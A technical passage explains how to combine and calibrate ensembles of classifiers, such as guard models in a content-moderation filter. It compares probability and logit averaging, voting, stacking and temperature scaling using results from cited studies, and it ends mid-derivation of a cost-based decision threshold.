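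Averaging logits can also let one extreme member outweigh the others. If two members give a message a 90% probability of harm and the third gives it one in a million, the mean probability is 60%, but averaging the logits gives 4%. A disguised request that one member scores as almost certainly harmless could therefore pass a filter that averages logits, even though the other two would have flagged it.

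This sensitivity is useful when a member is certain because it has detected decisive evidence. That member should outweigh two that have not detected it, and the probability mean prevents this. But if the member is merely overconfident, the logit mean gives its mistake the most weight. The logit mean is therefore reliable only if the difference between 99% and 99.9999% is meaningful, which engineers can rarely check because it would take millions of labelled items.

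The log loss shows the same trade-off. If the message in the example is harmful, the log loss is 0.92 for the probability mean and 0.36 for the logit mean. If it is harmless, the figures are 0.51 and 1.20. Like the probability mean, the logit mean cannot do worse than the members' average log loss. This follows from

$$-\log \tilde p(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m -\log p_m(y) + \log Z, \qquad Z = \sum_j \prod_m p_m(j)^{1/M}$$

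where y is the true class. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, and the ordinary means add up to 1 over the classes, so Z is at most 1 and its logarithm is at most 0.

One good member limits the damage that the others can do only if the ensemble averages probabilities. With M members, the log loss of the average exceeds the best member's by at most log M, which is 1.10 for three members. *Generating health variables for a synthetic population of Santa Catarina, Brazil* (2026) relies on this property. Its ensemble combines a random forest, which can give a rare class a probability of exactly zero, with a logistic regression, which never does, and a third classifier. The average is therefore always positive. A geometric mean would rule the class out if any member gave it zero.

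Zeros also arise from rounding. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, notes that very confident predictions stored in single precision can become exactly 0 or 1, and that raw logits are not always available. An engineer who has only probabilities can average their logarithms instead. These differ from the logits by a constant for each member, and *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) notes that adding a constant to all of one member's logits does not change the pooled probabilities. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the engineer has to set a minimum probability, and this arbitrary choice determines how strongly one member can veto a class.

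### Logit averaging raises confidence

The logit mean also differs from the probability mean when all members agree on the class. If three members give the same class probabilities of 99.9%, 90% and 90%, the probability mean is 93.3% and the logit mean is 97.7%. With two classes, the logit mean is always at least as confident as the probability mean when the members agree, because the sigmoid curve flattens as logits rise above zero. The earlier proof that an ensemble cannot be more confident than its average member therefore does not apply to logit averaging.

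Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks*, measured the effect on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Each ensemble had five networks. They trained some networks with strong regularization, including heavy dropout, added noise and rotations of up to 45 degrees, which made them underconfident. Others had weak regularization and became overconfident. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for averaged probabilities and the second for averaged logits:

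| Ensemble | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, underconfident members | 89.5% / 89.6% | 84.3% / 88.0% | 5.2% / 2.5% |
| FashionMNIST, underconfident members | 92.7% / 92.6% | 87.9% / 90.2% | 5.2% / 2.9% |
| MNIST, underconfident members | 99.0% / 99.0% | 98.2% / 98.9% | 1.0% / 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, overconfident members | 88.7% / 88.9% | 89.4% / 96.2% | 3.0% / 7.4% |
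| FashionMNIST, overconfident members | 94.5% / 94.6% | 95.9% / 98.4% | 2.0% / 4.1% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but averaging logits raised confidence in every case. This roughly halved the ECE of the underconfident ensembles and more than doubled that of the overconfident ones. Log loss also rose for the overconfident CIFAR-10 ensemble, from 0.41 to 0.54. Averaging logits therefore needs a further correction if the goal is to reduce overconfidence.

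The harm was greatest on images that the networks could not recognize. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues added so much noise to clothing images that any prediction would be unreliable. On these images, averaging logits raised the average confidence of the five-network ensemble with underconfident members from 81.4% to 99.8%. In a variant that ran each network 100 times with dropout, confidence rose from 51.3% to 94.6%, higher than the 83.8% it had on correctly classified images. AUROC, here the chance that a correctly classified image receives a higher confidence than a noisy one, fell from 84.8% to 42.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so sending the least confident images to a reviewer would have been worse than choosing images at random. Noise can produce very large logits, which dominate the mean.

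Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues recommend averaging probabilities in safety-critical applications. They did not test whether applying temperature scaling to the members or to the averaged logits would change the result.

### When members see different evidence

The strongest results in favour of logit averaging come from ensembles whose members receive different inputs. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (Burenko and Vetrov, 2026) combined networks that classify short clips from the sound alone with networks that use only the video. In ensembles of two to eight members, averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every size and averaging uncalibrated probabilities the lowest. Calibrating the members before averaging their probabilities gave results in between.

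A likely reason is that one network often has clear evidence where the other has almost none. A silent clip gives the sound network little evidence, so its logits should be small and the averaged logits should depend mostly on the video network, whereas averaging probabilities gives both networks' predictions equal weight.

In Burenko and Vetrov's tests, averaging logits gave better calibration than averaging probabilities, except when one network was badly calibrated. In one test, they split the ImageNet photographs between two networks and showed each a different photograph of the same class. The ECE was 2.4% with averaged logits and 12.1% with averaged probabilities. On the sound and video clips, logits also did better when both networks had the full training set, with an ECE of 3.2% compared with 10.1%. But when the video network had only a third of the training data, its own ECE was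 47.4%, and averaging probabilities did better, with an ECE of 12.8% compared with 26.0% for logits.

Several copies of a guard model that read the same message are closer to an ordinary ensemble, where the choice of what to average matters less for accuracy. Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham (2023), in *The Effects of Ensembling on Long-Tailed Data*, found no significant difference in accuracy between averaging logits and averaging probabilities when all classes were equally common. They found that averaging logits helped when some classes were rare, but only when combined with training losses that correct for the imbalance.

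### What a vote gains and loses

The case for majority voting rests on independent errors. Suppose five members each have an 80% chance of classifying an item correctly, independently of one another. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right, which has a probability of

$$10 \times 0.8^3 \times 0.2^2 + 5 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.2 + 0.8^5 = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 94.2\%$$

Correlated errors reduce this gain. In a simple model, the five members all give the same answer on a share ρ of the items and judge the rest independently, so any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The accuracy of the vote is then 0.8ρ + 0.942(1 − ρ), which is 87.1% at a correlation of 0.5, 82.8% at 0.8, and 80%, the same as a single member, at 1.

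Even networks of very different designs make errors that are far from independent. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, trained six networks from three families to sort brain scans into three kinds of tumor and "no tumor". Each was wrong on about 5% of the 1,600 test images. All six were wrong together on 52 images (3.25%), whereas with independent errors this would have happened on about one image in 64 million.

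Voting also discards how confident the members were. Three members that each give "harmless" 51% produce the same unanimous vote as three that each give it 99%. In Asare's comparison, the vote and the probability mean had the same accuracy, 95.44%, but the log loss was 0.422 for the vote and 0.207 for the mean. The vote's figure must depend on a small minimum probability, because the true class received no votes on those 52 images and the log loss would otherwise be infinite. A vote of five members also has only six possible results, from 0 to 5 votes for "harmful", so a platform could not use it to set separate thresholds at 5% and 15%.

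Weighting votes by accuracy changes little when the classifiers are about equally accurate. *Skin lesion detection based on an ensemble of deep convolutional neural network* (2017) gave four networks weights between 0.846 and 0.895, partly to resolve ties. With weights this similar, the class with the most votes always wins, so the weights affect the result only when the count is tied.

### Learned weights need the right data

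Stacking can correct a member's overconfidence and reduce the influence of a poor member, but it must be fitted to labelled data. Asare's stacking model was a logistic regression on the 24 log-probabilities that six networks produce for four classes. In its usual form, such a regression has 96 weights and four constants. Asare also tested a weighted probability mean, which needs only one weight per network.

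With 1,093 validation images to fit them, neither method clearly beat the plain average:

| Method | Fitted on | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability mean | nothing | 95.4% | 0.207 |
| Weighted probability mean | validation images | 95.5% | 0.234 |
| Stacking | validation images | 95.8% | 0.236 |
| Stacking | other test images | 97.5% | 0.084 |

The validation images came from the same collection as the training images, and the networks classified 98% to 99% of them correctly. The test images came from a different mix of sources and were harder. For the last row, Asare fitted the stacking model on four fifths of the test images and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. No image influenced its own prediction, but the model could learn how the test images differed from the training images. The jump to 97.5% therefore shows how much stacking can gain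 from labelled data like those it will be used on. A developer may not have such data before deployment.

Learned weights can also favour members that are less accurate on new data. The weighted mean gave 71% of the weight to MedSigLIP, a network pretrained on medical images and text, and none to ViT-L/16, a general-purpose vision transformer. On 1,675 scans from a separate dataset, ViT-L/16 was the most accurate of the six networks (95.0%) and MedSigLIP was the least accurate (77.6%).

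Learned weights can help when the data used to learn them match the data the ensemble will classify. In a doctoral thesis, Fabricius compared a learned linear combination with plain averaging on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the learned combination was better in most cases. A moderation service would need a steady supply of newly labelled messages to maintain that match.

### Estimating weights without labels

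In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate how reliable human annotators are without knowing the true labels. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) applies it to binary classifiers. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each member detects a seizure when there is one and how often it correctly reports none. It uses these rates to improve its estimates of the labels, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize. A member that often contradicts the consensus loses influence.

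Kuzin, Isupova and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Ensembles by Estimating Confusion Matrices*, extended the method to predicted probabilities and called the result soft Dawid–Skene. A confusion matrix records how often a classifier predicts each class for each true class. In their version, its entries $\pi^{(m)}_{jl}$ describe how much probability member m tends to give to class l when the true class is j. The score of class j is

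$$\log \nu_j + \sum_m \sum_l \left(\pi^{(m)}_{jl} - 1\right)\log p_m(l) - \sum_m \log B\!\left(\pi^{(m)}_j\right)$$

where $\nu_j$ is the estimated frequency of class j and B is a normalizing term. The middle part is a weighted sum of log-probabilities, so the method is a relative of logit averaging, but it can also learn from habitual mistakes. For example, if a member usually gives "wolf" a high probability when the true class is "husky", its vote for "wolf" becomes evidence for "husky".

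Kuzin and colleagues tested ensembles, mostly of three networks, on rotated digits and on corrupted images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On the rotated digits, methods that used only the members' predicted classes were as accurate as plain averaging but had worse ECE and Brier scores, which again shows that discarding the members' confidence makes the ensemble's probabilities worse. Soft Dawid–Skene usually matched or improved on plain averaging. On CIFAR-100 images with added noise, it reduced the ECE from 47.6% to 41.9%, while accuracy stayed at 11.6%. On ImageNet images with artificial frost, it reduced the ECE from 4.1% to 3.4%, but log loss rose from 3.478 to 3.492.

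The confusion matrices may have contributed little to the improvement on CIFAR-100. The method starts from the plain average and takes a tiny step towards the new estimate in each round. With the published settings for that dataset, 90.4% of the final prediction is still the plain average. If the ensemble was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was 47.6 + 11.6 = 59.2%. Multiplying that by 0.904 gives 53.5%, and therefore an ECE of 53.5 − 11.6 = 41.9%, exactly the reported figure. The same calculation reproduces the results for ensembles of five, seven and ten networks. Lowering every confidence by about a tenth would have had the same effect.

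Kuzin and colleagues report very poor results when they took full steps instead of tiny ones. One reason may be that the method assumes the members' errors are independent given the true class, which they acknowledge is false for networks of the same design trained on the same data. They also chose the step sizes by hand after comparing accuracy, ECE, Brier score and log loss, so the procedure as a whole did use labels. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, however, soft Dawid–Skene improved both calibration and accuracy, and uniformly reducing confidence could not have improved accuracy.

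### Choosing a rule for a moderation filter

Averaging probabilities is the best starting point when the ensemble consists of several versions of one guard model that read the same messages. It needs no labelled data, and a single faulty member can do only limited damage to the average or its log loss. The average is also easy to interpret as the expected probability of harm from a randomly chosen member.

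Averaging logits makes sense if the members are underconfident on held-out data, or if they examine different evidence, such as the text of a post and its image. Voting suits members that return only a label, as some commercial services do. It is also the easiest rule to explain to a user who appeals, since "four of five classifiers flagged this message" requires no knowledge of probabilities.

The maximum rule is reasonable when missing a harmful item is far worse than a false alarm, or when each member specializes in a different kind of harm. However, false alarms add up across members. If five members each wrongly flag 2% of harmless messages, independently, the ensemble flags 9.6% of them. Stacking is worth the extra work when the members differ clearly in quality and the service can keep refitting the weights on recent, labelled traffic.

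## Is an averaged prediction calibrated, or must it be recalibrated?

An averaged prediction is calibrated only by luck. Averaging lowers confidence and usually raises accuracy, and both changes move the ensemble away from overconfidence and towards underconfidence. If the gap is average confidence minus accuracy, then

$$\text{gap of ensemble} = \text{average gap of members} - (\text{drop in confidence} + \text{gain in accuracy})$$

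Here are two invented ensembles. In both, averaging lowers confidence by 4 points and raises accuracy by 4 points:

| Members | Members' confidence / accuracy | Ensemble's confidence / accuracy | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% / 80% | 86% / 84% | +10 points | +2 points |
| Calibrated | 80% / 80% | 76% / 84% | 0 | −8 points |

Averaging removes most of the overconfidence in the first ensemble but makes the second one underconfident. In a moderation filter, underconfidence is less dangerous than overconfidence, but it makes the filter send human reviewers messages that it could have handled alone.

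### Why calibrated members make an underconfident ensemble

Wu and Gales proved that the second case is unavoidable whenever averaging improves accuracy. Suppose that every member's average confidence equals its accuracy and that the same is true of the ensemble. The ensemble's confidence is at most the members' average confidence, so

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{ens}} = \text{confidence}_{\text{ens}} \le \text{mean confidence}_{\text{members}} = \text{mean accuracy}_{\text{members}}$$

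If every member of an ensemble is calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than its members are on average, the ensemble is underconfident by at least the difference in accuracy.

The proof concerns averages over a whole dataset, which is the weakest form of calibration. At a single confidence level, the same bound holds only if the members are calibrated on exactly the group of items that the ensemble places at that level, and they generally are not. Wu and Gales acknowledge that a complete theoretical answer is missing.

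They also proved that averaging preserves a different kind of calibration. If each member's average probability for a class matches how often the class occurs, so does the ensemble's. An ensemble can meet this condition and still be underconfident. Suppose it gives 50 messages a 70% probability of harm, and 45 of them are harmful. It gives another 50 a 30% probability, and 5 are harmful. The average probability of harm is 50%, which matches the share of messages that are harmful, but the ensemble's confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 90%.

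In experiments on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling calibrated the members well, but their average was underconfident for all three network designs that Wu and Gales tested this way. The best temperature for the ensemble was always lower than the best one for its members. Wu and Gales also calibrated ensembles of four different designs separately and combined them with fitted weights. Recalibration helped here too, as a further round of temperature scaling reduced the combination's ECE from 2.2% to 1.2%.

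### Correcting an underconfident average

An underconfident ensemble needs a temperature below 1. Suppose a two-class ensemble gives a group of items a confidence of 80%, but classifies 90% of them correctly. The logit of 80% is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, and the logit of 90% is 2.197. The temperature that turns one into the other is

$$T = \frac{1.386}{2.197} = 0.63$$

An ensemble that averages probabilities has no logits of its own, but the logarithms of its averaged probabilities serve the same purpose. Dividing them by T and applying the softmax gives

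$$p^*_k = \frac{\bar p_k^{\,1/T}}{\sum_j \bar p_j^{\,1/T}}$$

With T = 0.63, a prediction of 80% becomes 90%, 60% becomes 66%, and 95% becomes 99%. A temperature fitted to this one group corrects the others only if they are underconfident to a matching degree, so in practice engineers fit T to all the held-out items at once.

Wu and Gales relaxed this restriction by dividing predictions into six groups by the ensemble's confidence and fitting a temperature to each group:

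| Network design | ECE, no scaling | One temperature | Six temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 11.6% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| DenseNet-100 | 2.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

The extra temperatures helped two designs and made little difference to the others. A single temperature already gave LeNet most of the improvement, and DenseNet-121 needed no correction.

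### Calibrating before or after averaging

An engineer can calibrate each member and then average, or average first and calibrate the result. Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, compared both orders. Their clearest figures come from networks trained on the full CIFAR-100 training set:

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
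| Single network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Single network, calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Plain average | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Average of calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Average, then calibrated | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors for all 100 classes. Calibrating the networks first was the worst choice for the ensemble, whose ECE of 13.2% was higher than a single uncalibrated network's. This agrees with Wu and Gales's proof. Averaging raised accuracy by 7.6 points, so an ensemble of perfectly calibrated networks would have been underconfident by at least that much. The drop in confidence accounts for most of the rest of the ECE.

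Plain averaging reduced the ECE from 9.8% to 5.9%, but some of the remaining error must come from underconfidence. An ECE of 9.8% means that the networks were overconfident by at most 9.8 points overall, and the gain in accuracy alone removed 7.6 of those points. The ensemble could therefore be overconfident by no more than 2.2 points overall, which is too little to account for its ECE of 5.9%. Rahaman and Thiery also found that the best temperature for the ensemble was below 1 in all their experiments, which fits this explanation.

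Their main interest was in small training sets, where single networks tend to be badly calibrated and training many of them is cheap. They used 1,000 labelled images each from CIFAR-10 and two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, and 5,000 each from CIFAR-100 and a set of retinal photographs for diagnosing diabetic eye disease. From these they reserved between 50 and 500 images for fitting temperatures, and repeated every experiment with 50 different choices of the reserved images. Each ensemble had 30 networks. They compared four procedures:

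1. Average the probabilities and make no correction.
2. Fit a separate temperature to each network, then average.
3. Divide the logits of all networks by one shared temperature before averaging, but choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss for the average.
4. Average first, then fit one temperature to the result.

The uncorrected average had a much better log loss and Brier score than a single calibrated network, but a much worse ECE. Separate temperatures did worse than either of the last two procedures, which performed about equally. Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first because it is slightly simpler, and report that it can halve the ECE of a standard deep ensemble when training data are scarce. Replacing the mean with a median, or discarding extreme predictions before averaging, did not consistently help.

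The third procedure also scales the members before averaging, yet it works because the shared temperature leaves each network slightly overconfident, and averaging then removes about that much overconfidence. Whether the temperature is fitted to the ensemble's predictions or to those of its members therefore matters more than whether the scaling comes before or after averaging. This would also explain why Wu and Gales obtained low ECEs, between 1.6% and 3.2%, with a separate temperature for each member, since they appear to have chosen those temperatures to minimize the ensemble's ECE.

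Averaging first has the further advantage that the correction cannot change the class the ensemble predicts. Scaling the members first can change it, because the temperature affects how much a very confident member contributes to the average.

### Training methods that already lower confidence

The small-data ensembles were so underconfident partly because of mixup, a method of data augmentation, which means enlarging the training set with altered examples. Mixup blends two random training images and their labels in the same proportion:

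$$x^* = \gamma x + (1-\gamma)x', \qquad y^* = \gamma y + (1-\gamma)y'$$

If γ is 0.7, x is a cat and x′ is a dog, the network trains on an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog and learns to predict those probabilities. Most of its training targets are therefore below 100%, so it tends to be underconfident on ordinary images. Rahaman and Thiery found the same problem with two kinds of ensemble that need less computation. On CIFAR-100 with mixup, averaging 20 networks produced by dropout raised the ECE from 4.9% to 9.1%.

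Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, studied this interaction in more detail. Mixup and ensembles had each improved calibration when used alone, so researchers expected the combination to do better still. Wen and colleagues trained deep ensembles of four large networks and measured ECE on the ordinary test images and on corrupted versions of them, with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise and blur:

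| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| Mixup | 6.2% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Class-adjusted mixup | 1.9% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| AugMix | 0.6% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 6.7% |

On ordinary images, mixup raised accuracy slightly, from 96.7% to 97.1% on CIFAR-10, but made the ECE almost eight times as high. Wen and colleagues attribute the higher ECE to correcting overconfidence twice. Softened labels lower the confidence of every network, which helps a single network that has no other protection against overconfidence, but averaging then lowers confidence again.

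Label smoothing, which also softens the targets, had the same effect, especially when it moved 20% or more of the target probability away from the true class. AugMix blends several altered versions of one image but keeps the original label. It improved the calibration of the CIFAR-10 ensemble, but on CIFAR-100 the ensemble's ECE was more than twice as high as with standard training, so keeping the original labels does not guarantee a calibrated ensemble.

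Wen and colleagues propose class-adjusted mixup as a remedy. After each pass through the training data, they compare confidence with accuracy for each class on held-out images, and in the next pass they apply mixup only to classes on which the model is overconfident. Cats and dogs, which are hard to tell apart, received mixup in more than 80% of the passes, while cars and ships received it in fewer than 10%. The remedy fully removed mixup's harm to calibration for BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights. Its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 1.8% with standard training, 6.4% with mixup and 1.2% with the class-adjusted version. For deep ensembles, the remedy removed only part of the harm, probably because averaging lowers their confidence more.

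Wen and colleagues tested only images and left open whether the same happens with text, but the arithmetic does not depend on the type of data. A developer who fine-tunes guard models with label smoothing and then averages them also applies two corrections for overconfidence, and should check whether the result is underconfident.

### Tuning the ensemble as a whole

Engineers usually choose temperature and other settings for a single network and then copy them to every member. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested whether it is better to choose these settings by the ensemble's log loss on held-out data. They trained ensembles of four members to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and chemical compounds, and ensembles of eight to classify forest cover types and news articles.

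For temperature, the answer was the same as in the earlier studies. The table gives the ensemble's ECE when the engineer reserves 5% of the training data for fitting:

| Task | No scaling | Temperature fitted to each member | Temperature fitted to the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Chemical compounds | 2.8% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Forest cover | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
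| News articles | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The news task is the closest of the four to content moderation. On that task, calibrating the members separately doubled the ensemble's ECE, and calibrating the ensemble itself did not improve on the plain average. On the chemical compounds, any scaling made the ECE worse. Reserving 5% of that dataset's 3,288 training examples leaves only about 160 for fitting the scaling, but reserving 20% did not help either. An engineer should therefore compare the ensemble with and without scaling on data used neither to train the members nor to fit the scaling.

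The clearest gains came from early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out data no longer improves. When Fredsgaard and Schmidt monitored the ensemble's loss instead of each member's, training lasted longer. The members generally became worse calibrated, but the ensemble had a lower error rate and log loss on all four tasks, and its ECE improved on three and held steady on the fourth. Longer training had made the members overconfident, and averaging corrected this, so temperature scaling brought no significant further benefit.

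The same pattern held more weakly for weight decay, the penalty on large weights. On three tasks, the best penalty for the ensemble was smaller than the best for a single network. Using the smaller penalty reduced the ECE on photographs from 0.9% to 0.6%. On forest cover, it reduced errors but raised the ECE from 0.1% to 0.4%. Finding the best penalty for an ensemble also requires training a whole ensemble for every candidate value, whereas fitting a temperature or monitoring a shared loss adds almost no computation.

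### How much held-out data the correction needs

All these methods need labelled data that no member of the ensemble was trained on. Rahaman and Thiery tried fitting the temperature on the training data, but this did not improve calibration. Networks classify their own training examples so accurately that the gap between confidence and accuracy does not show there.

This is a problem for ensembles made from cross-validation models, because no item is new to all of them, so none can be used to test the average. Fredsgaard and Schmidt propose a compromise in which each member shares half of its held-out items with one neighbour and half with another. Pairs of members can then be evaluated on items that neither has trained on. A pair is a poor substitute for the whole ensemble when fitting a temperature, though, because averaging two members usually lowers confidence less than averaging eight.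 On the news task, with 5% of the data held out for each member, a temperature fitted to pairs gave an ECE of 2.8%, compared with 2.1% for one fitted to the whole ensemble.

Fitting the temperature on a very small held-out set can make predictions much worse. With 100 photographs, the ensemble's average log loss rose from 0.13 to 1.05, and the results varied so much between runs that a few must have failed badly. The likely cause is that some held-out sets contained too few errors. This ensemble misclassifies about 4% of photographs, so a set of 50 has roughly a one in eight chance of containing no errors. In that case, lowering the temperature always reduces the log loss on the set, and the fitted value heads towards zero. With 250 photographs, and so about ten errors, the fit was reliable. Rahaman and Thiery could manage with 50 images because their networks, trained on fewer than 1,000,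 made many more mistakes.

Reserving too much data is also harmful. Holding out 20% of the photographs raised the ensemble's error rate from 4.1% to 4.7%, because each member had fewer training examples. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that holding out 1% to 5% of the data usually worked best. For an accurate guard model, it makes sense to count the errors in the held-out set as well as the items.

### Whether different weights would be enough

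Another approach is to average the members with unequal weights. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) provides a statistical test of whether this could work. The paper calls a set of classifiers calibrated if at least one weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, is calibrated. The test rejects a set when the data are inconsistent with every such weighting, and it often rejected ensembles of deep networks.

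Reweighting the members cannot calibrate every ensemble, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest of the members' probabilities. If three members give a group of messages probabilities of 95%, 97% and 99%, and the true frequency is 90%, every weighting is overconfident. Temperature scaling can move the prediction outside the members' range.

### Comparing an ensemble with a calibrated single network

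Many studies compare an ensemble with an uncalibrated single network, which exaggerates the benefit of averaging. In Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 results, the uncalibrated ensemble had an ECE of 5.9%, compared with 9.8% for the uncalibrated single network. After both were calibrated, the single network had the lower ECE, at 2.1% compared with 3.4%. Temperature scaling a single network would therefore have been enough for anyone who only wanted a low ECE on data similar to the training data.

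On the other measures, the ensemble kept most of its lead. Its advantage in log loss shrank from 0.39 to 0.30, and its advantage in accuracy remained 7.6 points, since temperature scaling cannot correct a single network's mistakes. On Fredsgaard and Schmidt's news task, calibration reduced the average member's log loss from 0.32 to 0.29, closing roughly 40% of the gap to the ensemble, whose log loss was about 0.235 with or without scaling. The two methods therefore complement each other, and Gillis and Trappenberg also treat calibration after training as a complement to the ensemble methods in their survey.

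### When the data change

Hekler and colleagues found that when underconfident single networks were corrected with a temperature fitted on clean images, they were overconfident on corrupted ones. Correcting an underconfident ensemble carries the same risk. In the earlier example, the ensemble was right 90% of the time when its confidence was 80%, so a temperature of 0.63 raised that confidence to 90%. Suppose users then adopt a new way of disguising harmful requests, and the ensemble is right on only 70% of the messages to which it gives 80%. It would be overconfident by 10 percentage points without the correction and by 20 with it.

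Temperature scaling could worsen the calibration of mixup ensembles on corrupted images, because the low confidence it would remove helped their calibration on those images. Wen and colleagues found that adding temperature scaling to class-adjusted mixup improved calibration on ordinary test images but not on corrupted ones.

Rahaman and Thiery observed a related pattern within a single test set. They used a separate network to measure how far each CIFAR-10 test image was from the nearest of their 1,000 training images. Confidence rose relative to accuracy as this distance increased, whatever the amount of mixup. A single temperature for all images cannot correct both underconfidence near the training data and overconfidence far from it.

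But the correction sometimes works on altered data. In another of Rahaman and Thiery's tests, an ensemble trained with mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images classified images with added noise with 64.6% accuracy, and calibrating the average reduced the ECE from 15.1% to 1.7%. The plain average was presumably still underconfident on these images, so raising its confidence helped. The outcome depends on whether the ensemble remains underconfident on the new data, which an engineer can find out only by labelling some of them. A moderation service can regularly have people label a random sample of recent messages and then refit the temperature. It cannot do this for an attack that has not yet appeared, and Gillis and Trappenberg list calibration under such changes among the field's open problems.

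## What happens to a rare harmful class when predictions are averaged?

When harmful messages are rare, an ensemble can be well calibrated overall and still miss most of them, because harmless messages dominate any calibration measure taken over all messages. Averaging can make this worse. If only one member assigns a harmful message a high probability of harm, the other members' predictions lower the average, often below the usual 50% decision threshold. But the message usually still scores far above ordinary traffic, so a lower threshold can catch it.

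### Precision, recall and AUPRC

If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, a filter that lets everything through is 99% accurate. Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016), in *Reviving Threshold-Moving*, therefore call accuracy a misleading measure for imbalanced data. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags. With TP for harmful messages flagged, FP for harmless messages flagged and FN for harmful messages missed,

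$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. The filter that lets everything through has an F1 of 0 for harmful messages and 0.995 for harmless ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.50.

Precision depends heavily on how rare harm is. A filter that flags 90 of the 100 harmful messages and 1% of the 9,900 harmless ones raises 99 false alarms, so its precision is 90/189, or 48%. If it flagged 2% of the harmless messages, its precision would drop to 31%, but the curve behind AUROC, which plots recall against the false alarm rate, would barely change. For this reason, Collell and colleagues prefer curves that plot precision against recall. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the first filter would have a precision of 99%, so a balanced test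 set can make a filter look far more precise than it would be in use.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall. A classifier that guesses at random would have an AUPRC close to the share of harmful items, here 1%, and an AUROC of 50%. AUPRC values are therefore comparable only between test sets with similar shares of harmful items. Like AUROC, AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores.

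### Why overall calibration can mislead

If 1% of messages are harmful, a classifier that gives every message a 1% probability of harm is perfectly calibrated but identifies none of the harmful ones. It predicts "harmless" with 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score of 0.0099 and log loss of 0.056 also look good, but only because harmful messages are rare.

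ECE can also fail to reflect errors in low probabilities. With ten equal-width bins, every message with a predicted harm probability below 10% falls into the same bin. A classifier could give half the messages 0% and the other half 2%, with 1% of each half harmful, and its ECE would be zero.

Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, found that classifiers trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimate the probability of the rare class on items that belong to it, even when overall calibration seems good. Some of this underestimation is unavoidable. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 100 messages a 50% probability of harm, and 50 of them are harmful. Another 50 harmful messages are scattered among 9,900 that each get about 0.5%. The average probability for the harmful messages is about 25%, although every stated probability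 is correct. Raising all the probabilities would spoil the calibration, so the classifier needs to separate the classes better.

### When one member recognizes the harm

Suppose one of an ensemble's five members gives a harmful message a 95% probability of harm and the other four give it 5%. The average is 23%, so a filter with a threshold of 50% misses the message. To reach 50%, the other four members would have to average almost 39%. This is unlikely when harm is rare, because a member that detects no sign of harm gives a message a probability near the overall share of harmful messages. Averaging logits instead would lower the result to 15%.

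If all five members give an ordinary message a 1% probability of being harmful, the average is also 1%, so the harmful message stands out and a threshold of 10% would catch it. Averaging also suppresses false alarms raised by a single member. At a fixed threshold of 50%, it can therefore raise precision and lower recall. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

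### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows how to choose a threshold when the errors have different costs. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the message is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Allowing it has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Flagging is the better choice when

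$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}} \le p\,C_{\text{miss}}$$

which rearranges to

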